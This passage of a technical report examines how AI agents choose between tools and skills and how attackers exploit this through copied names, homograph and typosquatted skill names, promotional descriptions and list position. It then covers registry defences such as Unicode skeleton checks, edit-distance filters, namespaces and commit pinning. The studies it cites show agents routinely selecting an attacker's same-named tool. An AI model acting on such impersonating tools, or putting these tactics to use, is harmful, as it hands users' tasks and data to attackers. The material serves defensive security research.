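In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings more often than the second by 72 percentage points, or 86% to 14% if a model always picks one. Promotional wording could outweigh position. Given five tools, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the one with a heavily promotional description in every trial, regardless of its place in the list. Claude chose it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% by chance.

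Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, rotated the order of five interchangeable tools and scrambled their names, descriptions and parameters separately. They measured the change in the model's choices as

½ (|p₁ − p′₁| + … + |p₅ − p′₅|),

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the shares of choices that tool i received before and after the scrambling. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters produced a change of 0.45, as if 45% of the choices had moved to another tool. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. The replacement names were random strings, however, and an imitation is designed to look familiar.

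The most careful comparison of plausible names comes from Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* They gave five models tools that differed in one field at a time, balanced the positions, and estimated the chance of choosing the tool in position i as

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

For names, xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common name and 0 if it has the less common one. β is the effect of the more common name, and γᵢ is the effect of position i. In an email-sending task, GPT-5.4 mini had a β of 1.98, so it was about exp(1.98) ≈ 7 times as likely to choose a tool named `send_email` as one named `send_gmail` in the same position.

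Tool names rarely had effects this clear. Only 6 of the 29 numerical estimates could be distinguished from zero, compared with 21 of 30 for descriptions and 23 of 28 for parameter schemas. In an order-placing task, when two tools differed only in server name or only in tool name, all five models chose the tool listed first in 92–100% of trials.

Names mattered much more in a test by Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, because some of theirs had nothing to do with the task. A trusted server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, and an attacker's server offered another with the same description and compatible inputs. The attacker's tool had either an unrelated name or exactly the trusted one. Each model ran 50 trials with each name:

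| Model | Chose the attacker's tool, unrelated name | Chose the attacker's tool, same name | Asked the user, same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 100% | 0% |

A copied description barely helped the attacker when the tool had an unrelated name, but `send_email` and `send_gmail` usually did about equally well. A model seems to use names to rule out tools that don't fit the task, and then to give names less weight when several fit, which would explain both results.

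The figures for identical names need some caution. The models chose a tool in 195 of those 250 trials and never chose the trusted one. If the two tools had looked identical to the models and their positions had varied, the choices should have split roughly evenly. Anbiaee and colleagues don't report randomising the order, so a fixed order could explain the result, as could the way the client handled a call to a name that two servers shared.

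They also let the attacker offer up to ten tools, using near-copies of the trusted name where the client didn't allow duplicates. With extra tools whose inputs were compatible but whose descriptions were unrelated to the task, Qwen3.7 Max chose an attacker's tool in every trial, up from 40%, while DeepSeek V3 never chose one, down from 28%. Publishing many copies of one malicious skill, as the ClawHavoc attackers did, could therefore have very different effects on different models.

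*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack in which a tool uses a trusted name with `_v1` added, then returns a false error message containing malicious instructions. The attack's success rate depends on both the name and the message, so it doesn't measure the effect of the name alone.

### Which results apply to skills

A skill's description probably affects the model's choice as a tool's does, since persuasive sentences swayed the choice between tools and later, in the ClawHub experiment, between skills. A skill's catalog entry has no list of inputs, so parameter schemas don't affect the choice, and the name, description and order may matter more for skills than for tools.

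Order probably matters for skills too, since the catalog is also a list, but none of these experiments tested skills. If a client sorts its catalog alphabetically, an attacker can choose a name that puts their skill before or after the real one. `pdf-procesing`, with one "s" missing, comes before `pdf-processing`, while `pdf-processing-pro` comes after it. Shuffling the list would remove this advantage.

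An agent can also load no skills at all, and this happens often in large catalogs. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents tasks along with the skills needed to solve them and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of needed skills that the agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they loaded none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. The same models picked 73.9% of the needed skills from the full catalog when choosing skills was their only task.

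The agents rarely loaded a near-duplicate such as `pdf-reader` in place of `pdf`. They did so in only 3.79% of runs, even with 1,000 extra skills. This suggests that accidental confusion is rare, but the test did not cover an attacker who deliberately copies a skill's description. The extra skills came from a general marketplace sample, and none duplicated a needed skill.

In a smaller, ten-task test, the researchers hid parts of the irrelevant skills' catalog entries. Agents loaded 18.3% of the needed skills when they could see the full entries, 43.7% when the irrelevant names were hidden and 63.3% when the irrelevant descriptions were hidden. Descriptions therefore interfered more than names, although each model ran each task only once.

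Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a short list of skills before the agent starts work. With 10,000 extra skills, a method that combined embedding search with a language model put 72.2% of the needed skills on the list, compared with 62.0% for embedding search alone. A short list would help agents use their skills, but it could also lead an agent to use a malicious copy it would otherwise have ignored. Embedding search would also let an attacker use the ranking methods from the ClawHub experiment on skills the user has already installed.

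Random choice doesn't solve the problem either. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest treating competing providers fairly by having a small model remove unsuitable tools and then picking at random from the rest. If an attacker added one convincing copy of a single trusted skill, the copy would get half of the tasks, and five copies would get five sixths.

### What the name contributes on its own

No published experiment appears to have compared a trusted skill with an imitation while changing only the name. The tool experiments suggest that an imitation's name mainly has to fit the task, and nearly any close copy of `pdf-processing` does. If the descriptions are identical and the order is random, the model may choose the imitation for about half of the tasks, even if it never confuses the two names. A more persuasive description could raise that share.

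The name could matter more when the model can't see a skill's description, as when Claude Code leaves out the descriptions of little-used skills to save space. A newly installed imitation might then be listed by name only, and `pdf-processing-pro` could have an advantage over a less descriptive name.

An experiment could measure this with pairs of harmless skills that have identical descriptions and instructions:

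| Comparison | Names | Effect it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two ordinary names of similar meaning | The model's preferences when neither name is an imitation |
| Misspelling | `pdf-processing` and `pdf-procesing` | A missing letter |
| Homograph | `pdf-processing` and the same name with a Cyrillic "o" | A look-alike letter, which changes how the tokenizer splits the name |
| Added word | `pdf-processing` and `pdf-processing-pro` | A suffix that suggests a better version |
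| Description | The control names, with one persuasive sentence added | The sentence without an imitated name |

The researchers would repeat the comparisons with many skills, since the results for one PDF skill might not apply to others. They would show each pair in both orders, alongside several unrelated skills, which would make the catalog more realistic and might reduce the effect of being listed first. In the experiments by Li, Qiao and Gao, position hid most other effects when there were only two tools. In the description test, the added sentence would appear equally often with each name. The researchers would also have to hide the file paths or make them equally informative, since a path could reveal which skill came from a cloned repository.

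For each trial, the researchers would record whether the model loaded the original, the imitation, both or neither, and whether it asked the user. They would test several current models and report each one separately, because an average would hide the difference between Claude, which asks the user, and GPT-5.4, which chooses without asking. If the choices were independent, about 200 per comparison would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, and about 800 to distinguish a 55% preference. The test would need more because choices about the same skill tend to be similar.

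A second round could repeat the comparisons without descriptions, and a third could have the user ask for the original by name.

### When the user names a skill

When a user types a command such as `/pdf-processing`, the client looks up the name itself, so a persuasive description or a high position in the list can't change the result. Agent Skills also suggests that clients show matching names as the user types. This brings back some of the risk, because someone who types `/pdf-proc` may see both `pdf-procesing` and `pdf-processing` and pick the wrong one.

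When a user makes a request in ordinary words, such as "use the PDF processing skill", the model chooses which skill to use. It is more likely to choose the original if the user gives its exact name, but it can still pick a similarly named one.

Naming the publisher in the request may not help. In the experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 still chose the attacker's tool every time its name and description matched those of the trusted tool. A model can follow an instruction to use example-org's skill only if it can identify which skill comes from example-org, and the standard catalog entry doesn't include the publisher.

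### A fixed list of names

Clients that load skills through an activation tool can restrict which names the model may pass to it. Agent Skills recommends listing the valid names in the tool's definition, so that the model doesn't call for a skill that doesn't exist. The list might be:

```
data-analysis
pdf-processing
pdf-processing-pro
```

If the model's provider enforces the list while the model writes, the model can't produce an invented name such as `pdf-form-extractor`. Otherwise, the client has to reject the call. Either way, the invented name can't activate anything. But `pdf-processing-pro` is on the list because the user or the agent installed it, and the list doesn't show which skill to trust.

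A strictly enforced list makes the model's choice more exact, whether or not the choice is good, so it could even help a homograph attack. The model would be less likely to retype the Cyrillic "o" as an ordinary one, which would otherwise keep the malicious skill from loading. The same rule would also protect a Russian publisher's honest skill from the opposite mistake.

The list also doesn't apply when the model opens a skill's file directly or writes an install command, and invented names are most dangerous during installation. According to *Skills That Don't Exist*, 25 names covered 63% of the nonexistent skills that one model recommended, and 50 names covered 96%. An attacker could register that many by hand. A client could reduce this risk by letting agents install only skills that a registry search has returned. An unregistered name would then fail to install, but one that an attacker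 had registered could still appear in the search results.

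## How registries can check a new name

A client can only choose among installed skills, but a registry can refuse a new name or hold it for review before anyone can install the skill. The registry can check the name by itself, for example for a Cyrillic letter. It can also compare the name with protected names, such as those of its own programs and its most popular skills.

### Permitted characters and normalization

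According to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, as it stood in May 2026, a slug on ClawHub must match this pattern:

```
^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]*$
```

The slug must start with a lowercase letter from a to z or a digit, and the rest may also include hyphens. This pattern blocks the Cyrillic "o" and other letters outside that range, but not misspellings. It permits `pdf--processing` and `pdf-processing-`, although the skill format forbids double hyphens and hyphens at the end. A registry that applied only this pattern could list either name beside `pdf-processing`.

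A registry that accepts other alphabets can still reject characters that few authors need. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), Unicode Technical Standard 39, marks every character as allowed or restricted in names. Restricted characters include invisible characters, obsolete letters and the letters of historic writing systems. The Cyrillic "о" is allowed because Russian needs it.

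The registry can then refuse any name that NFKC normalization changes, such as `pdf-processing` in full-width letters. This is safer than silently converting the name to a spelling that may already belong to someone else.

### A ban on mixed alphabets

Few honest authors put a single Cyrillic letter in an English word, so a registry can refuse names that mix alphabets. The standard's test gives each character c a set S(c) of the scripts, or writing systems, in which people use it. Digits and hyphens count as belonging to every script. The test then takes the scripts that all the characters have in common:

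R = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ).

A name mixes scripts if no single script contains all its letters. The registry refuses `pdf-prоcessing` with a Cyrillic "о" because the other letters are Latin. The name `сору` looks like the Latin "copy" but passes the check because all its letters are Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium gives an all-Cyrillic spelling of "scope" as an example of the same gap.

Some honest names do mix scripts, especially when they contain an abbreviation such as PDF. The standard therefore defines several levels of strictness, each of which also accepts everything that the stricter levels accept:

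| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens | `pdf-processing` |
| Single script | Names in any one script | `перевод` |
| Highly restrictive | Latin combined with Japanese, Korean or Chinese writing | `pdf-まとめ` |
| Moderately restrictive | Latin combined with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | `pdf-თარგმანი` |
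| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture | `pdf-перевод` |

The Japanese, Georgian and Russian names in the last three rows are all plausible for PDF skills. The standard excludes Cyrillic and Greek from the fourth level because many of their letters resemble Latin ones, so the only level that accepts `pdf-перевод` ("PDF translation") also accepts the imitation with one Cyrillic letter.

A registry could avoid this by testing each part between hyphens separately. Both `pdf` and `перевод` would pass, while `prоcessing` would still fail. The all-Cyrillic `сору` would also pass, so the registry would have to compare it with existing names.

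### The skeleton comparison

The standard's method for comparing names uses a published list called the confusables table. For each listed character, the table gives a standard look-alike. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, the software developer paultendo counts 6,565 characters in the table. These are the lines needed for the examples here, with code points on the left:

```
043E → 006F         Cyrillic о → o
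0441 → 0063         Cyrillic с → c
0440 → 0070         Cyrillic р → p
0443 → 0079         Cyrillic у → y
006D → 0072 006E    m → rn
0031 → 006C         1 → l
0030 → 004F         0 → capital O
```

To compute a name's skeleton, a program takes four steps:

1. Convert the name to NFD, a form of Unicode that splits an accented letter into a plain letter and an accent.
2. Remove characters that software normally ignores when it displays text, such as the zero-width space.
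3. Replace each remaining character with its look-alike from the table, or keep it if the table doesn't list it.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

For Hebrew, Arabic and other right-to-left writing, the program first arranges the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two names are confusable if their skeletons are equal.

Only step 3 changes `pdf-prоcessing`. It replaces the Cyrillic "о" with a Latin one, which produces the skeleton `pdf-processing`. The trusted name has the same skeleton, so the registry would detect the imitation. For the Cyrillic `сору`, step 3 replaces all four letters and produces `copy`.

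The program has to convert the protected name too. `forrn-filler` doesn't change, but `form-filler` becomes `forrn-filler`, because the table replaces "m" with "rn".

| New name | Its skeleton | Protected name | Its skeleton | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pdf-prоcessing` (Cyrillic o) | `pdf-processing` | `pdf-processing` | `pdf-processing` | Yes |
| `сору` (all Cyrillic) | `copy` | `copy` | `copy` | Yes |
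| `forrn-filler` | `forrn-filler` | `form-filler` | `forrn-filler` | Yes |
| `htm1-export` | `htrnl-export` | `html-export` | `htrnl-export` | Yes |
| `d0cx-tools` | `dOcx-tools` | `docx-tools` | `docx-tools` | No |
| `pdf-procesing` | `pdf-procesing` | `pdf-processing` | `pdf-processing` | No |

The method misses `d0cx-tools` because the table replaces a zero with a capital O. Converting the skeletons to lowercase before comparing them fixes this. paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* reports that the chat server Ergo does this to stop people from impersonating one another's nicknames. Ergo also removed the rule that turns "m" into "rn", because it caused false alarms. Under that rule, the legitimate names `modem-setup` and `modern-setup` have the same skeleton. A skill registry might keep the rule but send such matches to a reviewer, since "rn" can pass for "m" on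 a web page.

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, also compares the skeleton of a domain name with those of well-known domains. A skill registry could do the same with the names of its popular skills. The check would be fast because the registry could store the popular names' skeletons in an index and look up each new name's skeleton there. It would have to recompute the index whenever it adopted a new version of Unicode, because the Unicode Consortium changes the table of confusable characters between versions.

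The table is incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared rendered characters and found 377 missing look-alikes for the letters l, i and j alone. Two of the closest matches come from Nabataean, an ancient script, and Pahawh Hmong, a script with few users. A list of permitted characters based on the standard would exclude both scripts, so a registry should check names against that list as well as comparing skeletons.

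NFKC and the confusables table can also convert the same character differently. NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into "s", but the table turns it into "f", which looks similar. The skeleton of `ſummarize` therefore begins with "f" and doesn't match the skeleton of `summarize`. According to paultendo, 31 characters cause this kind of conflict. A registry avoids these conflicts if it refuses every name that NFKC changes before it compares skeletons.

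### Edit distance to a protected name

A skeleton can't detect a missing letter. For misspellings, a registry can use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of name a and the first j characters of name b. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and otherwise

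d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + x },

where x is 0 if the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, and 1 if not. The three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The distance from `pdf-procesing` to `pdf-processing` is 1.

One changed letter matters more in a short name than in a long one, so many tools divide the distance by the length of the longer name:

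similarity = 1 − distance / longer length.

*Skill name typosquatting*, by the security company Xygeni, describes a detector that compares each skill name with a list of well-known names and flags similarities of at least 0.82 but less than 1. Xygeni calls the measure "NormalizedLevenshtein" and doesn't print a formula, but its example fits the formula above. The name `gogle-workspace` is one edit away from `google-workspace`, which has 16 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. Xygeni gives about 0.94, whereas dividing by the shorter length would have given 0.93.

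If that is the formula, the detector would treat these names as follows, provided that each protected name is on its list:

| New name | Protected name | Edits | Similarity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gogle-workspace` | `google-workspace` | 1 | 0.94 | Yes |
| `pdf-procesing` | `pdf-processing` | 1 | 0.93 | Yes |
| `clawhud` | `clawhub` | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| `forrn-filler` | `form-filler` | 2 | 0.83 | Yes |
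| `gmall` | `gmail` | 1 | 0.80 | No |
| `pdf-processing-pro` | `pdf-processing` | 4 | 0.78 | No |
| `google-workspace-helper` | `google-workspace` | 7 | 0.70 | No |
| `сору` (all Cyrillic) | `copy` | 4 | 0.00 | No |
| `tsv-export` | `csv-export` | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| `pdf-render` | `pdf-reader` | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |

The last two rows would be false alarms if the skills were legitimate, because CSV and TSV are different file formats and rendering a PDF is a different task from reading one.

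The detector flags a name with k edits only if the longer of the two names has at least k/0.18 characters, which works out to 6 characters for one edit, 12 for two and 17 for three. So it misses a single changed letter in any five-letter name. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch `gmall`, but it would also flag `csv-import` as an imitation of `csv-export`.

If `clawhub` were on the list, the detector would flag only four of the 28 ClawHavoc names in Koi's "typosquats" category: the three with a doubled letter and `clawhub1`. It would miss `clawhubcli`, which scores 0.70, and the 22 names with five random characters after `clawhub-`, which score 0.54. It would also miss the malicious skill named exactly `clawhub`, because a similarity of 1 is outside the range. Xygeni has a separate check for exact copies of a client's built-in commands, but it doesn't cover exact copies of well-known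 skill names.

A registry could also flag any new name that contains a protected one. This would catch `google-workspace-helper` and all 24 of the ClawHub names that the distance check misses. But a developer who writes a skill for Google Workspace has a good reason to include its name. The rule works better for names like `clawhub`, which few outside developers need, than for the name of a service that hundreds of skills connect to.

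### Reserved words

A reserved word is one that only certain publishers, or none, may use. Because aigent looks for `anthropic` and `claude` only as whole parts between hyphens, it would accept `openclaude-improved`, one of the TrojanPony names. A registry could catch such names by searching for the reserved word anywhere in them. But it would also reject names in which the reserved word is part of an unrelated word, so long, unusual words are easier to reserve than short ones.

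Comparing skeletons would also catch a "claude" spelled with a Cyrillic "с", which aigent accepts.

Reserved words work best when the registry knows who should own them. ClawHub can reserve `clawhub` and `openclaw` without asking anyone, and according to an alert on OffSeq's Radar, it improved how it reserves its official scopes after the scope-squatting case. It can't as easily decide who should own `pdf-processing`, because any developer might choose that description as a name.

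### What package registries do about similar names

Registries for ordinary software have applied such rules for years. Since 2017, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has ignored punctuation when comparing a new name with existing ones. Because `react-native` exists, npm refuses `reactnative`, though the author can still publish under a personal scope. If a skill registry already had `pdf-processing`, the same rule would block `pdf--processing` and `pdfprocessing`.

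PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, compares names after removing hyphens, underscores and dots. It also treats l, i and 1 as the same character, and o and 0 as the same. If `html-export` exists, nobody else can register `htm1-export`. This check catches swaps between the ASCII characters people most often confuse and takes very little computation, but it misses `forrn-filler`, which uses "rn" to imitate "m", and the misspelling `pdf-procesing`.

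crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, refuses a name that differs from an existing one only in capital letters or in the use of hyphens and underscores. It also looks for likely misspellings of popular packages, such as swapped or missing letters. When it finds one, it emails the registry's staff and doesn't block the package. The author of an honest package with a similar name therefore loses no time, but a malicious package can be available until somebody reads the email.

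*Defending Against Package Typosquatting* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how well such comparisons can work. It describes a separate tool that warns users when they are about to install a little-used package whose name resembles a popular one. The tool flagged up to 99.4% of known typosquats and produced warnings for at most 0.5% of installs. Most installs are of popular packages, so the tool could flag a much higher share of new names. The detection rate covers only typosquats that somebody had already recognised.

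*ConfuGuard* (2025) first looks for similar names, then uses other information about each package, such as its maintainers and description, to exclude harmless ones. This reduced the false-positive rate from 80% to 28%. Spelling alone was evidently a poor way to tell attackers from honest developers, but a 28% rate is still too high for registries to refuse names automatically.

### What skill registries check now

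ClawHub has the clearest published rules. Besides the slug pattern, it requires a package's scope to match its publisher's account name. But account names can contain hyphens, dots and underscores, according to OpenClaw's documentation from June 2026. If no other check applies, strangers could register `example_org` and `example.org` and publish under scopes that look much like `@example-org`. ClawHub could prevent this by ignoring punctuation when it checks whether an account name is taken, as npm does for package names. The slug pattern also doesn't cover a listing's display name, which people browsing the site are likely to read first.

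ClawHub lets users report skills, and OpenClaw's *API and trust* lists misleading metadata as a possible reason. Reports can catch imitations that no formula would, but other users may have installed the skill before anyone notices the imitation.

The skills.sh directory lists skills from public repositories, so their authors choose the names on GitHub before skills.sh sees them. The directory could refuse to list an imitation, but people could still install the skill straight from its repository. skills.sh displays audits from three outside services, but their code is closed, so researchers can't check whether any of them compares names.

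Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, list the scanners that five registries use:

| Registry | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own moderation engine, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| SkillMD | SkillMD Review, Cisco's skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| SkillsMP | None |
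| skills.rest | None |

SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, so the largest collection in the table has no scanner at all.

### Whether scanners examine names

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own engine blocked only 7.4% of the malicious skills but none of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, with the language model Qwen3.6, blocked 95.1% of the malicious skills and 17.8% of the harmless ones. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. It blocked 93.0% of the malicious skills and 6.3% of the harmless ones, but no registry in the study uses it.

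All six scanners look mainly at what a skill contains. They search its files for password theft, hidden instructions and dangerous commands, and some check whether the code matches the description. A few findings concerned suspicious names, but only those of packages that a skill depends on. As the study describes them, none of the scanners compares a skill's own name with the names of other skills.

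The test couldn't have measured such a comparison well anyway, because although skill-vetter checks where a skill comes from, the test collections lacked information about publishers and reputation. Yang and colleagues therefore set aside 42 findings about unverified sources or reputation when they analysed the false alarms. A high detection rate in this study is no evidence that a scanner would stop a harmless-looking copy of `pdf-processing` that its publisher intends to alter later.

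A name check could sometimes add evidence that a content scanner lacks. One malicious skill in the test, `youtube-summarize-11y0i`, included instructions for users to copy a script from a website and run it. Cisco's scanner with DeepSeek-V4 treated this as an ordinary installation step and reported no threat. The name ends in five random characters, like most of the ClawHavoc names. That would be weak evidence by itself, but a registry could hold such skills for review when one account publishes dozens of them.

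*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawScan, the system that produces ClawHub's final verdict on a skill. ClawScan gives a language model, usually GPT-5.5, the results of three scanners along with the skill's metadata and origin, and the model classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. The model might detect that `clawhud` resembles `clawhub`, but the published pipeline has no separate step that compares a name with a protected list.

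The three scanners also rarely agree. All three flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. Koc and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the different things that the scanners inspect. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector examines what the instructions would let an agent do. By the same reasoning, a registry needs both a name check and a content scan.

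### False alarms at the scale of ClawHub

Even an accurate name check will mostly flag honest skills if imitations are rare. Let N be the number of skills, m the number of imitations, t the share of imitations that the check catches, and f the share of other skills that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

tm / (tm + f(N − m)).

Koc and colleagues counted 67,453 skills on ClawHub on 31 May 2026, of which ClawScan classified 206 as malicious. These verdicts are automated, so the count isn't exact, and nobody has published how many of the 206 imitate a trusted name. The table below shows the results of a hypothetical check that catches 95% of imitations and wrongly flags 1% of other skills, first if all 206 are imitations and then if only 17 are. The lower figure is 8% of 206, based on the share of skills in the ClawHavoc campaign that Koi placed in its ClawHub category.

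| Imitations | Caught | Other skills flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 196 | 672 | 23% |
| 17 | 16 | 674 | 2% |

In the second case, reviewers would look at about 42 honest skills for every imitation. For half of the alerts to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest skill in 4,200.

A registry therefore can't rely on a check of that quality to refuse names automatically, but it could still have people review the names the check flags. Between Koi's count in mid-February and the end of May, ClawHub grew by about 550 skills a day. If the check flagged 1% of new names, moderators would have five or six to review each day. If it flagged 17.8%, the rate at which Cisco's scanner flagged harmless skills in the test, they would have nearly a hundred.

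The number of protected names has a large effect on f. If two unrelated names have a one in 100,000 chance of being similar enough to trigger an alert, the chance that a new name triggers at least one alert against K protected names is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴷ.

The chance that a new name falsely matches at least one protected name in a distance check is 0.1% with 100 protected names, but 49% with all 67,453. These figures assume that names are independent, whereas many real names share words such as "pdf" and "export". Even so, a registry should limit distance checks to its most popular skills to avoid so many false matches. It can compare skeletons across the whole registry because skeleton matches between unrelated names are much rarer.

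### What stricter rules cost honest authors

A separate display name only partly solves the problem that an ASCII rule creates for authors who write in Russian, Chinese or Arabic, because users must still type the Latin slug. Transliteration also creates new ambiguities when a word has several Latin spellings.

Wider character sets also cause problems. Persian needs an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to write some words correctly. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the same letters mean "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. A ban on invisible characters would rule out the word for "a letter", and the skeleton method, which removes the character, would treat the two words as confusable. Turkish has a similar problem because the skeleton method treats its dotless "ı" as equivalent to "i".

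For registration, the standard suggests treating a suspicious character as a "soft no", where the registry refuses the name at first but lets the author appeal with more information. The same approach suits distance checks. A developer submitting `tsv-export` could explain in one sentence why the name resembles `csv-export`. But an attacker can also write a plausible explanation, so a reviewer would need to look at the skill and its publisher. Small registries may not have anyone to do this.

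Comparing a new name with existing ones also favours whoever published first. If an attacker registers `pdf-processing` before the developer who made that skill popular on GitHub, the check will reject that name or any close variant when the real developer tries to register it. Reserving well-known names in advance protects only the names that the registry's staff think of.

ClawHub has a procedure for disputes over names, described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. A claimant files a public form with evidence such as a project's GitHub history, control of its web domain, a trademark, or ownership of the same scope on npm or PyPI. Staff consider who already uses the name and how a change would affect users. They can reserve or transfer the name, rename or hide the existing listing, add a redirect, ask for more proof, or decline the claim. OpenClaw doesn't promise to transfer every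 matching name, and it tells people to report urgent security problems elsewhere.

Proof that an organisation owns a domain or a GitHub account can settle who should control `example-org`. It is much less useful for names like `pdf-processing` or `code-review`. Several developers may have used such a name in good faith for years, and none has a better claim to it. Giving such a name to one developer would force the rest to rename their skills and update every command and permission rule that uses the old names.

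## Tying a name to a publisher and to fixed content

A registry's name checks can't settle who should own `code-review`, and they don't apply to a skill that arrives in a cloned repository. Other defences let anyone use the short name, but they identify each skill by something else, such as the account that published it or the exact contents of its files.

| Defence | What it ties the name to | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves |
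|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher namespace | An account | A stranger's `code-review` in place of example-org's | A look-alike account, or an account name that changes hands |
| Verified publisher | An organisation | A false claim to be example-org | A malicious release from the real account |
| Content hash | Exact files | A change after the first copy | A first copy that was already wrong |
| Lockfile | An earlier choice of source and files | A different copy at the next reinstall | A bad first choice, or a bad update |
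| Digital signature | The holder of a key | A copy altered on its way to the user | A dishonest signer or a stolen key |
| Approved list | An earlier review | Any skill nobody has reviewed | A reviewer's mistake |

### Publisher namespaces

A namespace makes the publisher part of the name, so `@example-org/code-review` and `@other-dev/code-review` are different names. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, slugs on ClawHub aren't unique, and the owner and slug together identify a skill. The skills.sh directory uses GitHub's owner and repository names. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh has no publisher login of its own and lists a skill once somebody installs it with usage reporting turned on.

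The publisher's name often doesn't reach the user's disk. OpenClaw's *CLI* shows that ClawHub's install program unpacks `@example-org/code-review` into a folder named `code-review`, where other-dev's skill would also go. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw's own install command overwrites a workspace folder with the same slug only with the `--force` option. This should prevent the silent replacement that Orca Security found elsewhere, but the user still can't keep both skills in that folder. The `--as` option, which gives a skill a different local name, works only for Git repositories and local folders.

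Prefixes inside a client usually name a place or a package, not a publisher. lzw.me's *Namespaces and Skill Priority* describes an OpenCode plugin in which `project:git-helper` means the copy in the project and `user:git-helper` means the copy in the home folder. According to the guide, `user:git-helper` reaches the user's copy even when the project's copy overrides it. However, the code in the guide searches a table with one skill per name, and the plugin ignores later duplicates, so the overridden copy wouldn't be in the table.

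The same code also accepts a prefix that matches a namespace the skill itself declares. A project skill could therefore declare the namespace `user` and be invoked as `user:git-helper`. A prefix protects users only if the client or registry assigns it.

Even a reliable namespace does not prevent look-alike publisher names, such as `examp1e-org` with the digit 1 in place of the "l". Such an account is easy to create, since ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account in May 2026.

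### When a publisher's name changes hands

A publisher's name can be correct and still lead to a stranger. Suppose skills.sh lists a skill from `example-org/agent-skills` on GitHub:

1. The organisation renames its account to `example-labs`. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one.
2. The name `example-org` is now free, and an attacker registers it.
3. The attacker creates a repository named `agent-skills` under that account.
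4. The redirect stops, and the old listing leads to the attacker's repository.

If example-org had deleted its account instead, the old address would have failed until the attacker recreated it. GitHub blocks reuse of a repository's name once the repository passes a download threshold, so this method works against less popular repositories.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many listed skills were exposed to it in 2026. They registered the abandoned account names and entered the old repository names on GitHub, which showed whether GitHub would allow them, but they didn't create the repositories. They found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 skills:

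| Registry | Repositories | Exposed skills | Skills in the index | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 5 | 77 | 79,735 | About 1 in 1,040 |
| SkillsDirectory | 2 | 44 | 32,896 | About 1 in 750 |

The exposed skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. These are past downloads, but an attacker would reach only people who installed or updated a skill after the takeover. More than 121 skills were probably exposed, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. They kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

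The researchers recommend that registries distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does, so that an attacker who takes over a skill's GitHub address can't change the copy that users download. These copies also remain available when the source disappears. The researchers found 21,800 skills listed in the registries' indexes that no longer existed in the linked repositories.

Another protection is to record the identifier of a commit, which is one saved state of a Git repository. OpenClaw can install a skill listed on skills.sh from a commit that ClawHub recorded earlier. An attacker who recreated the repository could copy that commit but couldn't alter it without changing its identifier. The protection lasts only until ClawHub records a newer commit, which could be the attacker's.

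In November 2026, Vercel's installer began following renamed GitHub repositories and using their new names, according to Releasebot. A user who installs the skill between steps 1 and 2 should therefore get a record that points to `example-labs`. The change can't help someone who first installs it after step 4, because by then GitHub no longer redirects the old name.

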